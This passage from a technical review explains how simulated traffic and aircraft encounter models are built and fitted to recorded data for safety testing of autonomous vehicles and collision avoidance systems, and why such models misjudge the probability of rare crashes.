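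A small error in fitting recorded driving is also weak evidence that a model is right. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) found that one model fitted the recordings only marginally worse than the Gipps and Intelligent Driver models, although it was clearly inferior by other criteria. Recordings consist almost entirely of ordinary driving, where many different rules lead to similar gaps between cars. Modellers also usually add a large penalty for parameter values that would make a simulated car crash, so that the calibration avoids them.

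### How crash-free drivers hide danger

The people who build these models acknowledge this limitation. In *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) explain that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers "programmed to avoid collisions". Collisions do occur in simulations, because of unstable models or impossible starting positions, but Kesting and colleagues say these have no explanatory or predictive value. Neis and Beyerer conclude that a simulation cannot show whether a system would have avoided an accident if the traffic model had already ruled that accident out.

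*Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (Hou, Kusari and Lin, 2024) compared five models with about two hours of real driving, divided into 60 sequences of one car following another. The Gipps model, the Intelligent Driver Model and an adaptive cruise control model based on it had no collisions. The other two models collided in two of the sequences. Those collisions are errors, because no real driver crashed in any of the 60.

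In one near miss, a real driver changed lanes and ended up close behind another car, but did not slow down to restore a safe gap. When the car ahead braked, the driver had to brake hard. The simulated drivers did not reproduce the mistake that made the situation dangerous. They eased off at the start of the sequence, so they braked much more smoothly. The in-car videos also showed that distractions such as mobile phones were linked to large differences between the models and the real drivers.

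*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) shows how much the choice of parameters matters. The experiment placed an Intelligent Driver Model follower behind a car that braked on command. With the default parameters, the follower kept such a large gap that there was no contact. Laughter then varied the parameters from timid to aggressive and ran 4,200 braking tests, of which 30.2% ended in contact. A tester who had used only the default driver would have concluded that sudden braking was harmless. The 30.2% figure does not estimate how often real drivers crash, because the car ahead braked in every test and the mix of drivers did not come from recorded traffic.

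### Making simulated drivers fallible

The simplest repair is to limit braking to what a car can do, but with this change alone, the simulated driver still slams on the brakes too readily. Kesting and colleagues (2009) simulated a car merging 10 m ahead of another, with both travelling at 80 km/h. The gap was short but not shrinking, yet the Intelligent Driver Model braked at the limit of 8 m/s². Their improved version, in which the driver assumes that the car ahead will not suddenly change its acceleration, never braked harder than 2 m/s² in the same situation. In the 40 m example above, it would brake at about 2.9 m/s² instead of 17.6.

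The improved driver still reacts instantly. In a second simulation, the following car was travelling at 110 km/h when the slower car moved in 10 m ahead at 80 km/h. Both versions of the model avoided a crash, but a driver with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds would have closed the 10 m gap before braking. Braking limits can also cause errors. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) analyses a different model with a built-in limit and finds that its cars can come too close to the one ahead and even travel backwards.

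A reaction delay is easy to add. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) uses a braking limit and a buffer that delays each acceleration command by a fixed time. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) varies the delay from driver to driver, with an average of 1.2 seconds, and adds errors to drivers' estimates of the gap and the closing speed. Real drivers also react sooner when they expect trouble than when they are surprised.

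Calibration to normal traffic reveals little about that surprise. When Kesting and Treiber added a reaction time to their models, the fit to the recordings hardly changed, which suggests that drivers usually make up for their delay by anticipating what will happen. Modellers can add anticipation too, but it may bring back the original problem. *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* reports that simulated drivers who anticipate can avoid accidents even when their reaction time is longer than their headway.

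Varying the parameters, as Laughter did, produces tailgaters and hard brakers. But if each driver keeps the same parameters throughout, its level of aggression never changes, so a cautious driver never has a careless moment. The tester must also decide how common each type of driver should be.

The remaining fix is to let the simulated driver's attention lapse. Wang and colleagues describe cognitive models, which simulate where a driver looks, what the driver notices and how the driver judges danger. An ordinary car-following rule may then determine the driver's response. In the 40 m example, a driver who looks away for 2 seconds has 20 m left and must brake at 2.5 m/s², which is still manageable. After 3.5 seconds only 5 m remain, and the driver would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve. The crash depends on the driver looking away for a long time while the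 gap is closing, so the modeller needs to know how often drivers look away, for how long, and whether they do it less when traffic ahead is slowing.

Wang and colleagues say that no one has yet shown these models to be valid in critical situations. Researchers can calibrate the simulated errors to crash records, or replace the written rules with models fitted to recorded driving. Without such data, an expert also has to guess how often lapses occur.

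## Fitting a stochastic model to recorded behaviour

With enough recordings, a modeller can count people's mistakes instead of guessing how often they happen. Aviation engineers have worked this way since the 1980s with encounter models, which are stochastic models of how aircraft move when they come close to one another. They have used these models mainly to test the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft becomes a threat.

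Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that near mid-air collisions are too rare for testers to rely on replaying recorded encounters. Even a large archive contains few of them, so testers need a model that can generate millions of new encounters resembling the recorded ones, although replay would be simpler.

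### Finding encounters in radar tracks

The team, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, described each step in a technical report, *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). The data came from nine months of reports by more than 120 American radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. Software searched these for pairs of aircraft that came close, using an approximation of TCAS's threat-detection rule, and found about 5.2 million candidates.

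Stricter checks on distance and data quality cut these to 943,386. The team then removed pairs in which neither aircraft was receiving air traffic control services, because those needed a separate model. It also removed formation flights, approaches to parallel runways and encounters in special-use airspace, such as military areas. That left 411,867 encounters, about 8% of the candidates. Each of these steps depends on expert judgement. For example, a filter for formation flights could also discard two aircraft drifting closer together without either pilot noticing.

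The remaining tracks needed cleaning. A radar detects an aircraft only every 5 to 12 seconds, and the aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies to the radar, reports altitude in steps of 100 feet. The team deleted points that implied implausible motion, such as a climb or descent faster than 5,000 feet per minute. It then smoothed each track and filled in a value for every second. Smoothing removes noise, but it can make an abrupt manoeuvre look more gradual.

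The model should describe what aircraft do without a collision avoidance system, so that testers can add one and measure the difference. However, some of the recorded pilots may already have been following TCAS instructions. The radar data did not show when TCAS had issued an instruction, so Kochenderfer and colleagues could not remove its effects. They expected little bias, partly because American pilots responded to relatively few of the instructions.

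### Turning tracks into tables

Sixteen variables describe each encounter, including the altitude, the class of airspace, how fast each aircraft flies, climbs and turns, and how close the two aircraft get. Each encounter lasts 50 seconds, from 40 seconds before the closest approach to 10 seconds after it.

The modeller divides the range of each variable into bins and counts how many encounters fall into each. Airspeed has six bins, for example, and climb rate has nine. Within most bins, the model treats all values as equally likely, so a climb at 1,100 feet per minute is as probable as one at 1,900. Narrower bins would separate the two rates, but each bin would contain less data.

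The most direct model would be a single table with a cell for every combination of bins. For these sixteen variables, the table would have about 450 billion cells, and the recorded encounters would fill fewer than one in a million. Many ordinary combinations would have a count of zero. Treating all the variables as independent would avoid this problem, but the model would combine values that rarely occur together, such as a very fast climb and a very fast turn.

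A Bayesian network is a compromise between these extremes. It is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In a network with three variables, altitude might influence both climb rate and speed:

P(altitude, climb rate, speed) = P(altitude) × P(climb rate | altitude) × P(speed | altitude)

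The vertical bar means "given". The network has no arrow between climb rate and speed, so in this model, knowing one does not help to predict the other at a given altitude.

The table below gives figures for this network. The altitude and climb rate figures come from the counts in the American report and describe the higher aircraft in each pair. "Level" means climbing or descending at less than 400 feet per minute. The speed figures are invented for illustration.

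| | Below 10,000 ft | Above 10,000 ft |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 90% | 10% |
| Descending | 11% | 18% |
| Level | 79% | 66% |
| Climbing | 10% | 16% |
| Slower than 250 knots | 95% | 20% |
| 250 knots or faster | 5% | 80% |

Drawing an encounter by hand takes three random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.93, 0.88 and 0.35.

1. **Altitude:** Numbers up to 0.90 mean below 10,000 feet, so 0.93 puts the aircraft above it.
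2. **Climb rate:** In the right-hand column, numbers up to 0.18 mean descending and those up to 0.84 mean level. The draw of 0.88 makes the aircraft climb.
3. **Speed:** Numbers up to 0.20 mean slower than 250 knots, so 0.35 gives the faster bin.

The probability of this combination is 0.10 × 0.16 × 0.80, or about 1.3%. Sampling the full network works the same way, with more variables. The software draws each variable after the ones that point to it, then picks an exact value within the bin it drew.

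### Choosing the arrows

Software can choose a network's arrows by scoring candidate networks. A network scores well if it makes the recorded data probable without using more parameters than the data can support. For a related model of single aircraft, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared a network with no arrows, which had 16 parameters, with a fully connected one, which had 7,651,840. The highest-scoring network had 9,296.

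For the model of paired aircraft, experts still limited the search by allowing at most five arrows into any variable. They also fixed a general order for the variables, from airspace to aircraft type, then motion, and finally the positions at closest approach.

The modeller must also decide how to handle events that never appear in the recordings. Kochenderfer and colleagues added 1 to every count so that no event would have zero probability. The recordings contain no encounters above 29,000 feet in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, yet the model gives an encounter at that height a 1 in 5,723 probability of being in Class B. This figure results from adding 1 to each count in a table of that size, and is not evidence of how often such encounters happen.

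### Moving the aircraft forward

The starting network sets the initial motion of both aircraft and their relative positions at closest approach. The transition network then updates each aircraft's climb rate and turn rate once a second. It models flight as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

For example, in 75,704 one-second steps in the data, the higher aircraft started between 10,000 and 18,000 feet and was climbing at 1,000 to 2,000 feet per minute. It ended the step in the same climb-rate bin 73,743 times, in the next slower bin 944 times and in the next faster bin 1,017 times. A simulated aircraft in that bin therefore has a 97.4% chance of staying there for another second. It stays for about 39 seconds on average, and about 28% of aircraft that start in the bin remain there for the whole encounter.

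Older encounter models allowed each aircraft only one turn and one change of climb rate, so they could not test TCAS against an intruder that began to descend and then climbed again. The new model can generate that manoeuvre. But its Markov assumption leaves out pilots' intentions, so a simulated aircraft has no target altitude and levels off at random. A real pilot with permission to climb to 12,000 feet levels off there.

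Finally, the simulator shifts and rotates the two tracks so that the aircraft pass at the angle and distance that the starting network produced. The tester runs the encounter with and without the collision avoidance system and compares the results. To get a failure probability per flight hour, the tester needs the rate of encounters, which Kochenderfer and colleagues put at about 0.02 per hour. If 1 in 10,000 simulated encounters ended in a near mid-air collision, there would be about 2 near mid-air collisions per million flight hours.

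Kochenderfer and colleagues compared 10,000 generated encounters with the recordings, using features for which the network had no variable. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 11.4% of the generated encounters and 12.5% of the recorded ones. Slow-closing encounters, in which the aircraft are already near each other 40 seconds before their closest approach, made up 0.56% of the generated encounters and 0.34% of the recorded ones. The team considered these results realistic. However, the model produced 56 slow-closing encounters when the recorded rate would give about 34, and chance would not easily explain the difference. TCAS works less well in such encounters, so generating too many of them could make it look less effective than it is.

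A different problem arises if engineers also use an encounter model to design the system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS follows if-then rules, whereas the designers of its successor, ACAS X, derived its decisions from probabilistic models. If a tester draws encounters from the same model the designers used, the system and the test share the model's errors, and the test may not reveal them.

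### Linked and independent aircraft

The model described so far is a correlated encounter model, which applies when both aircraft have transponders and at least one is receiving air traffic control services. A controller may already have told one of them to turn or change altitude, so their movements are related, and the modeller has to fit the model to recordings of pairs of aircraft.

An uncorrelated model samples the two aircraft's tracks separately and then combines them. It suits encounters between pilots who fly by sight without a controller's help and come close by accident. The modeller needs only recordings of single aircraft, which are much easier to collect than recordings of close encounters. The first American version used recordings of 74,000 flight hours from two separate weeks.

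Drawing each aircraft's motion independently gives the wrong result when the motions are related. Suppose a controller stops one aircraft's climb 1,000 feet below another. Real encounters of this kind cluster around a separation of 1,000 feet, but independent draws would spread them over many separations and produce too many close passes. Motions can also be related without a controller when aircraft use the same small airport, because they follow the same circuit around the runway.

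A correlated model can be wrong when controllers or pilots behave differently from those in the recordings. The American data include few, if any, unmanned aircraft, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that the model would need adjusting if controllers handled unmanned aircraft differently. The model also represents coordination only in part, because its starting network links the two aircraft but its transition network has no arrows between them. If a recorded pilot saw the other aircraft and turned away, the counts include the turn but not the reason for it. Simulated aircraft therefore turn about as often as real ones, but not in response to each other.

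Different types of aircraft may also need different models. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, generated a million tracks from each of several uncorrelated models and measured how often the tracks fell into the same bins. Helicopter tracks overlapped with those of the original general model by 93% in their combinations of turn rate and climb rate, but by only 50% in altitude and airspace class, because helicopters usually fly lower. A tester who used the general model for helicopters would get plausible manoeuvres, but often at the wrong altitude or in the wrong airspace class. They also note that these models do not estimate how often aircraft meet, so testers need another source for that figure.

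Gliders and balloons are harder to model because most carry no transponder, and radar alone rarely gives a good track. In *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (2009), Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues used satellite-navigation recordings instead.

### Modelling aircraft that do not fly yet

Air taxis were harder to model in 2019 because none were in service to record. In *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) used an expert's judgement to model air taxi landings. Their software gives each possible action a value, with penalties for jerky motion, hard acceleration and high speed near the ground. To set the weight of each penalty, the expert compares two sets of landings generated with different weights and chooses the more realistic set. After each choice, the software favours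 weights that agree with it, while allowing for occasional mistakes by the expert. Katz and colleagues report that a few minutes of an expert's time are enough to generate realistic tracks.

The finished model is stochastic. It chooses among the available actions with a probability that grows exponentially with their value:

P(action) ∝ exp(λ × value)

The number λ controls how random the choices are. If two actions differ in value by 1, the model picks the worse one 27% of the time when λ is 1, but only 0.7% of the time when λ is 5. The expert's answers adjust the penalty weights, which influence what a good landing looks like. They leave λ unchanged, although it strongly affects how often poor landings occur.

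This model combines the two kinds of test environment, using expert judgement instead of recorded traffic. A tester can use it to search plausible landings for failures, but a failure probability calculated from it would depend on those judgements and on λ.

Maps can also replace some of the missing data. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (Weinert, 2019) addresses the lack of recordings of drones meeting other drones. Weinert assumed that drones would inspect structures such as railways, pipelines and power lines, and calculated trillions of distances between such structures in 16 locations. The results show how close two inspections could be, but not how often both would happen at once.

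### Fitting a model to road traffic

A stochastic model of road traffic also needs a starting state and a rule for each next step. The state s contains the position and speed of every vehicle, including the system under test. At each time step, the model gives every background vehicle a probability for each possible action a. The probability of a whole run is the product of these numbers:

p(run) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ p(aᵢ,ₜ | sₜ)

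Here s₀ is the starting state, i is the vehicle and t is the time step. The formula assumes that drivers choose independently given the state, and that the simulator calculates the resulting motion deterministically.

The result depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Suppose drivers brake hard in 1 of every 1,000 time steps. If the state omits what a driver was doing in the previous step, the model treats each step as independent, and five hard-braking steps in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,000 trillion. If the state includes whether the driver is already braking hard, and 90% of drivers who are braking hard continue in the next step, the probability of five in a row is about 1 in 1,500. Both models produce the same total amount of hard braking, but only the second produces sustained emergency stops at a plausible rate.

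The model uses recordings of people responding to other people to learn how background vehicles react. An automated car that stops where a human would drive on may create situations that rarely appear in the recordings, so the model would have to extrapolate.

### Tables, mixtures and neural networks

A modeller can represent these probabilities in several ways. A frequency table stores a number for every combination of bins. A mixture model adds several bell-shaped distributions, each covering a cluster of similar cases. Katz and colleagues mention such models for aircraft tracks near airports. A neural network calculates the probabilities from the traffic state, using parameters learned from recordings.

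| Model | Numbers to fit for 2 variables | Numbers to fit for 8 variables | What a tester can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, 10 bins per variable | 99 | About 100 million | Each probability and the number of recordings behind it |
| Mixture of 3 bell curves | 17 | 134 | The centre, spread and weight of each curve |
| Neural network | Depends on its design, often thousands or more | Depends on its design, often thousands or more | Its outputs for chosen inputs |

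A full table makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs recordings in every cell that matters. A Bayesian network needs fewer recordings because it leaves out arrows between some variables. A mixture model needs much less data than a full table because each recording also affects the probability of similar values, but the modeller has to assume that the clusters are roughly bell-shaped. This assumption matters most in the tail. A mixture model can also give some probability to impossible values, such as a negative gap between cars.

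Neural networks can use much more of the scene, including the road layout and every nearby vehicle. They usually need many recordings, and a tester cannot easily see which recordings support a particular prediction. If the network outputs a probability for each action, the tester can still multiply these to get the probability of a run. A network that only generates examples does not directly provide this probability.

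### Sampling the mistakes of sensors

The driving software also depends on what its sensors detect. Simulating camera images or laser measurements in detail takes a lot of computation, so some testers use a perception error model instead. It starts with the true positions of nearby objects and adds errors drawn from a probability distribution, such as missing a pedestrian or placing a cyclist half a metre too far to the left. The driving software then plans using this flawed data.

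In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built a stochastic model of perception errors because many simulators do not provide the probability of their sensor errors. They ran a simulation several times, compared the perception software's output with the true scene, and estimated the probability of each error given the true state. Failures are easier to search for with this model because the search covers a few errors in position and speed instead of the many values in an image. But because the errors came from simulated sensors, any flaws in that simulation carry over to the model.

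A realistic error model has to account for an object's distance, its size and whether something is partly hiding it. The model also needs memory, for the same reason as the model of hard braking. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will often miss the same pedestrian in the next, and a long gap in detection is more dangerous than several isolated misses.

When an error model simulates the perception software's mistakes as part of the environment, the perception software is no longer part of the system under test. The test can show how the planning software handles those mistakes, but it cannot uncover a new kind of perception failure. Engineers also need to check the error model, and perhaps refit it, whenever they update the perception software.

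### Generative driving simulators

Newer simulators can generate sensor data directly. Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model, which produces camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or a flooded street with floating furniture.

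Engineers can describe the scene in words, set the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or change how the tested car drives. For example, they can replay a recorded encounter to find out whether the car could safely have continued instead of giving way. Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded drive produce visual errors when the car strays too far from the original route, because the recording does not show what was there. Waymo says its model remains realistic in such cases. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would receive.

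None of this supplies the probabilities needed for a failure estimate, and Waymo gives none for its scenes. When an engineer asks for an elephant, the engineer has chosen the event and the model fills in the details. Like a hand-designed scenario, such a test can help only with falsification.

Letting the model determine the scenes would not solve this, because their frequencies would partly reflect its training videos, and people are more likely to film an elephant in the road than an empty road. Waymo could adjust the frequency of common conditions, such as rain, to match its driving records, but not the frequency of events that its cars have never encountered.

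For some conditions, a tester can get the missing probability from another source. Suppose that weather and traffic records show dense fog on 2% of the miles driven in the operating domain, and that the car crashes once per 100,000 miles in generated fog. Fog would then contribute 0.02 × 1/100,000 crashes per mile, or 2 crashes per 10 million miles, to the overall rate. This estimate is accurate only if the generated fog affects the sensors as real fog does and the other vehicles behave as they would in real fog.

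## Why fitted models misjudge rare events

Like a calibrated driver model, a stochastic model fitted to recorded traffic can closely reproduce everyday driving and still give the wrong probability of a crash. These errors have several sources, and a tester can check for each.

### Too few examples

Even large datasets contain few dangerous events. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes in SHRP 2, an American study that recorded millions of everyday driving trips. *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted 520 emergency lane changes from recordings of 110,500 vehicles on German motorways.

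When a modeller divides these totals into bins, the counts quickly become small. With ten bins for speed and ten for the gap, the 520 lane changes average about five per cell. A count of five is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the estimated probability could be three times the true value or less than half of it.

A tester can check for instability by fitting the model to each half of the recordings separately and seeing whether the predicted crash rate changes several-fold. A stable estimate can still be biased, however, because an imbalance in the recordings would appear in both halves. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) reports that SHRP 2 has too many young and old drivers, although it found that this hardly mattered for its own model.

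### The wrong tail shape

Suppose a modeller measures cars' acceleration at random moments and finds a mean of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.25 m/s². The modeller could fit either a normal distribution, the bell curve, or a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. The table compares the two, scaled to the same mean and variance.

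| Braking harder than | Standard deviations from the mean | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 2 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 3.75 m/s² | 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 150 |
| 5 m/s² | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 420 |
| 7.5 m/s² | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 5 in 10,000 |

In 50 measurements from either distribution, the modeller would expect about one case of braking beyond 2 standard deviations and probably none beyond 3. The data would look much the same, yet the two estimates for emergency braking differ by a factor of more than 500,000.

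Choosing the heavier tail isn't always safer. In the Student t distribution, about a third of the braking values above 7.5 m/s² also exceed 10 m/s², which most cars cannot achieve, so a test based on this distribution would include many impossible emergencies.

A measure of overall fit can hide this error because extreme values make up so little of the data. A better check is to count the extreme values in recordings the modeller did not use for fitting. In 10,000 measurements, the normal distribution predicts about 14 beyond 3 standard deviations on the braking side, and the Student t about 66. This check works only up to the most extreme values in the recordings.

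### Events that share a cause

The formula for a traffic run multiplies the drivers' probabilities, which is correct only if the state includes everything that affects several drivers at once.

Suppose each of two drivers is inattentive 0.1% of the time. If their lapses are independent, both are inattentive at once 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or one time in a million. Now suppose that low sun, present 1% of the time, raises each driver's rate to 5%. If the rate is about 0.05% the rest of the time, each driver is still inattentive 0.1% of the time overall. But the chance that both are inattentive becomes:

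0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025

Low sun makes two drivers about 25 times as likely to lapse at the same moment as they would be if their lapses were independent. For three drivers, the factor is about 1,250. A modeller who studies each driver separately could not detect this difference, because each driver's lapse rate is 0.1% in both cases.

To check for this error, a tester can measure how often the lapses coincide and compare that rate with the product of the separate rates. In a million recorded moments, the tester would expect about 25 joint lapses instead of one. Grouping the recordings by light, weather and time of day may then reveal the cause, which the modeller can add to the state.

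### Memory of a single time step

Many traffic models make the same Markov assumption as the aircraft encounter model. If a state lasts 1 second on average and the model runs in 0.1-second steps, the state has a 10% chance of ending at each step, however long it has already lasted.

Suppose 99 in 100 glances away from the road last 0.9 seconds and the other lasts 10.9 seconds, because the driver is reading a message. The average is 1 second. The one-step model reproduces this average, but it gives a glance of more than 10 seconds a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, instead of the true 1 in 100.

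A tester can find this error by comparing the longest simulated glances with the longest recorded ones. The modeller can correct it by giving the model a longer history or adding a state for reading a message.

### A world that changes

Recordings describe past traffic, and a small change in ordinary behaviour can have a large effect on rare events. If the mean of a normal distribution rises by half a standard deviation, the share of values above the old 2-standard-deviation mark roughly triples, while the share above the old 6-standard-deviation mark rises nearly twentyfold.

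A modeller can fit the model to data from earlier years and test its predictions on later ones. This reveals changes in driving that have already happened, but Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that people may drive differently around automated cars.

### The curse of rarity

More data would reduce some of these errors, but a neural network may learn little from it. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are so rare, and involve so many variables, that most driving data contains very little information about them.

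Networks misjudge rare events because of how they learn. Training software takes a batch of examples, calculates a change to the network's parameters for each one, and averages the changes. If one example in a million is dangerous, only about 1 in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples will contain a dangerous one. The other batches carry almost no information about danger, but their random variation still moves the parameters.

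Liu and Feng define an event's rarity r as −log₁₀ of its probability, so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. They compare the usual average with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero:

variance using all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance using only dangerous examples

The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that the squared size of the suggested changes is unrelated to whether an example is dangerous. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to be roughly true mainly at the start of training. The factor of a million for a rarity of 6 therefore applies to an idealised case and does not measure how much longer training takes.

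One response is to show the network dangerous examples more often. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a failure predictor on equal numbers of failures and successes. This makes failures easier to learn, but the network's output then overstates the real probability of failure. If real failures occur once in a million cases, an output of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about one in a million. Repeating the same few failures also doesn't show the network any new kinds of failure.

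Liu and Feng say that the shape of the tail is not essential to the curse of rarity. This is reasonable as a claim about learning, since a one-in-a-million event is hard to learn whichever distribution produces it. But a tester who needs a failure probability also needs the right shape, because the wrong one can change the estimate by a factor of 500,000.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a modeller can try to estimate crash risk from them with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used for floods and other extremes. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), the method needs no crash data, but it assumes that behaviour varies smoothly enough to extrapolate to events nobody has observed.

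The modeller first chooses a measure of danger, such as the time to collision, which reaches zero in a crash. The next step is to set a threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the near misses below it. This distribution gives the probability that a near miss is at least y seconds below the threshold:

P(at least y seconds below) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. With a threshold of 1.4 seconds, the probability of a crash is the value at y = 1.4.

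*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) fits this distribution to simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds, England. At one junction, the threshold is 1.4 seconds, with σ = 0.41 and ξ = −0.28. These values imply that about 1 near miss in 70,000 becomes a crash. If ξ were −0.26, the figure would be about 1 in 4,500. If it were −0.30, the tail would end before the time to collision reached zero, so the formula would give a crash zero probability.

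The researchers compared their predictions with police crash records from 2021 to 2023. They simulated five separate hours of traffic at each junction using a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 19 countries. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% range for the real crash rate. When they pooled the hours before fitting, only three did. At one junction, fitting the hours separately gave a prediction of 1.79 crashes a year, while pooling the same simulated traffic gave 0.01.

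The real crash rates were also uncertain. That junction had three crashes in three years, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. A prediction could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more and still count as correct.

Counting the simulated crashes directly gave much worse estimates. At one junction, one crash in five simulated hours scaled up to 1,752 a year, and the estimate for another was 47,304, compared with a real rate of 2.67. The rule-based drivers never crashed, and extrapolating from their near misses gave only zeros or invalid results. Liu, Prato and Markkula had left the rules at their default settings, whereas earlier successful studies had adjusted them to each junction.

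*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that collision estimates also depend heavily on the choice of danger measure and are sensitive to other fitting choices. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes recent work that applies the method to near misses recorded by automated vehicles' sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

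Extrapolation is least reliable when crashes and near misses have different causes. For example, most near misses may involve drivers who brake late, while some crashes involve drivers who never see the danger and don't brake. A distribution fitted to late braking would then be little use for predicting those crashes. A tester can check for this by comparing what drivers did in recorded crashes with what they did in the closest near misses.

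### Using expert judgement

A modeller can combine an expert's estimate with recorded data by treating the estimate as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a mistake at 1 in 10,000, and the modeller gives this the weight of 2 mistakes in 20,000 observations. If 100,000 real observations contain no such mistake, the combined estimate is 2 in 120,000, or 1 in 60,000. Doubling the expert's weight would make it 4 in 140,000, or 1 in 35,000.

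The estimate therefore depends on how much the modeller trusts the expert, and when the event has never occurred, the data cannot show how much trust is justified. The tester can at least repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest values that several experts consider plausible. If the failure probability changes a hundredfold, the estimate mainly reflects the experts' opinions.

Theories of behaviour offer a more structured form of judgement. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) estimates the probability of rare traffic events using bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited information and ability. A theory can link rare mistakes to ordinary choices, which are easier to observe. But if the rare mistakes have another cause, such as falling asleep, a good fit to ordinary choices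 won't reveal it.

### Adding crash records

Yan and colleagues used crash records to correct a neural network that simulates traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The network receives the last 2 seconds of every vehicle's movement and predicts a distribution for each vehicle's next positions. Before the correction, it reproduced ordinary driving well, but its simulated vehicles crashed far too often. It also has some of the weaknesses described above, because it uses normal distributions, draws each vehicle's movement separately and uses only 2 seconds of history.

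To correct the crash rate, Yan and colleagues added a check at every time step. If the predicted movements would cause a crash, the simulator either accepts it, with a set probability, or passes the movements to a second network that steers the vehicles apart. They tuned the acceptance probability in two steps:

1. **Crash rate:** They started with one acceptance probability for all crashes and multiplied it by the real crash rate divided by the simulated rate. If the simulation crashed four times too often, an acceptance probability of 10% became 2.5%. They repeated this until the rates were close.
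2. **Crash types:** They then gave each type its own probability. If rear-end crashes made up 40% of simulated crashes but 20% of real ones, the simulator would accept half as many.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, the final model produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. Liu and colleagues take a related approach in the Autoware test, scaling the probabilities of human errors until the mix of crash types matches real records.

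However, the check covers only the next step, or 0.4 seconds. It controls how often an imminent crash happens, but the network still determines how the vehicles get into danger.

In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (October 2026), Peng, Guo and colleagues address those earlier moments with a system called CrashSim. It starts with a recording of an ordinary street scene. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, uses the scene and statistics on real crash types to pick a vehicle that could become dangerous. The software then searches a library of reconstructed SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes for a similar event. From that event it takes 6 seconds of motion, the time when danger became apparent, and the time when the driver began an emergency response. Finally, a traffic generator trained on ordinary driving adapts this pattern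 to the recorded scene.

Peng and colleagues showed what parts of CrashSim contributed by removing them. The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, compared with 22% in the full system and 12% without the crash library. To match the real mix of crash categories, 9.3% of the full system's simulated crashes would have to change category, compared with 28.1% without the vision-language model.

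Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to create more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios, which separated good driving software from bad much more clearly than ordinary scenes did. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst of five driving planners grew from 0.08 to 0.58. But CrashSim steers scenes towards danger, so its output does not show how often crashes happen per mile. The library also inherits any bias in SHRP 2, whose recordings are more than a decade old. Because Peng and colleagues built each scenario around a recorded path for the tested car, a planner that leaves this path can have the same problem as in a replay.

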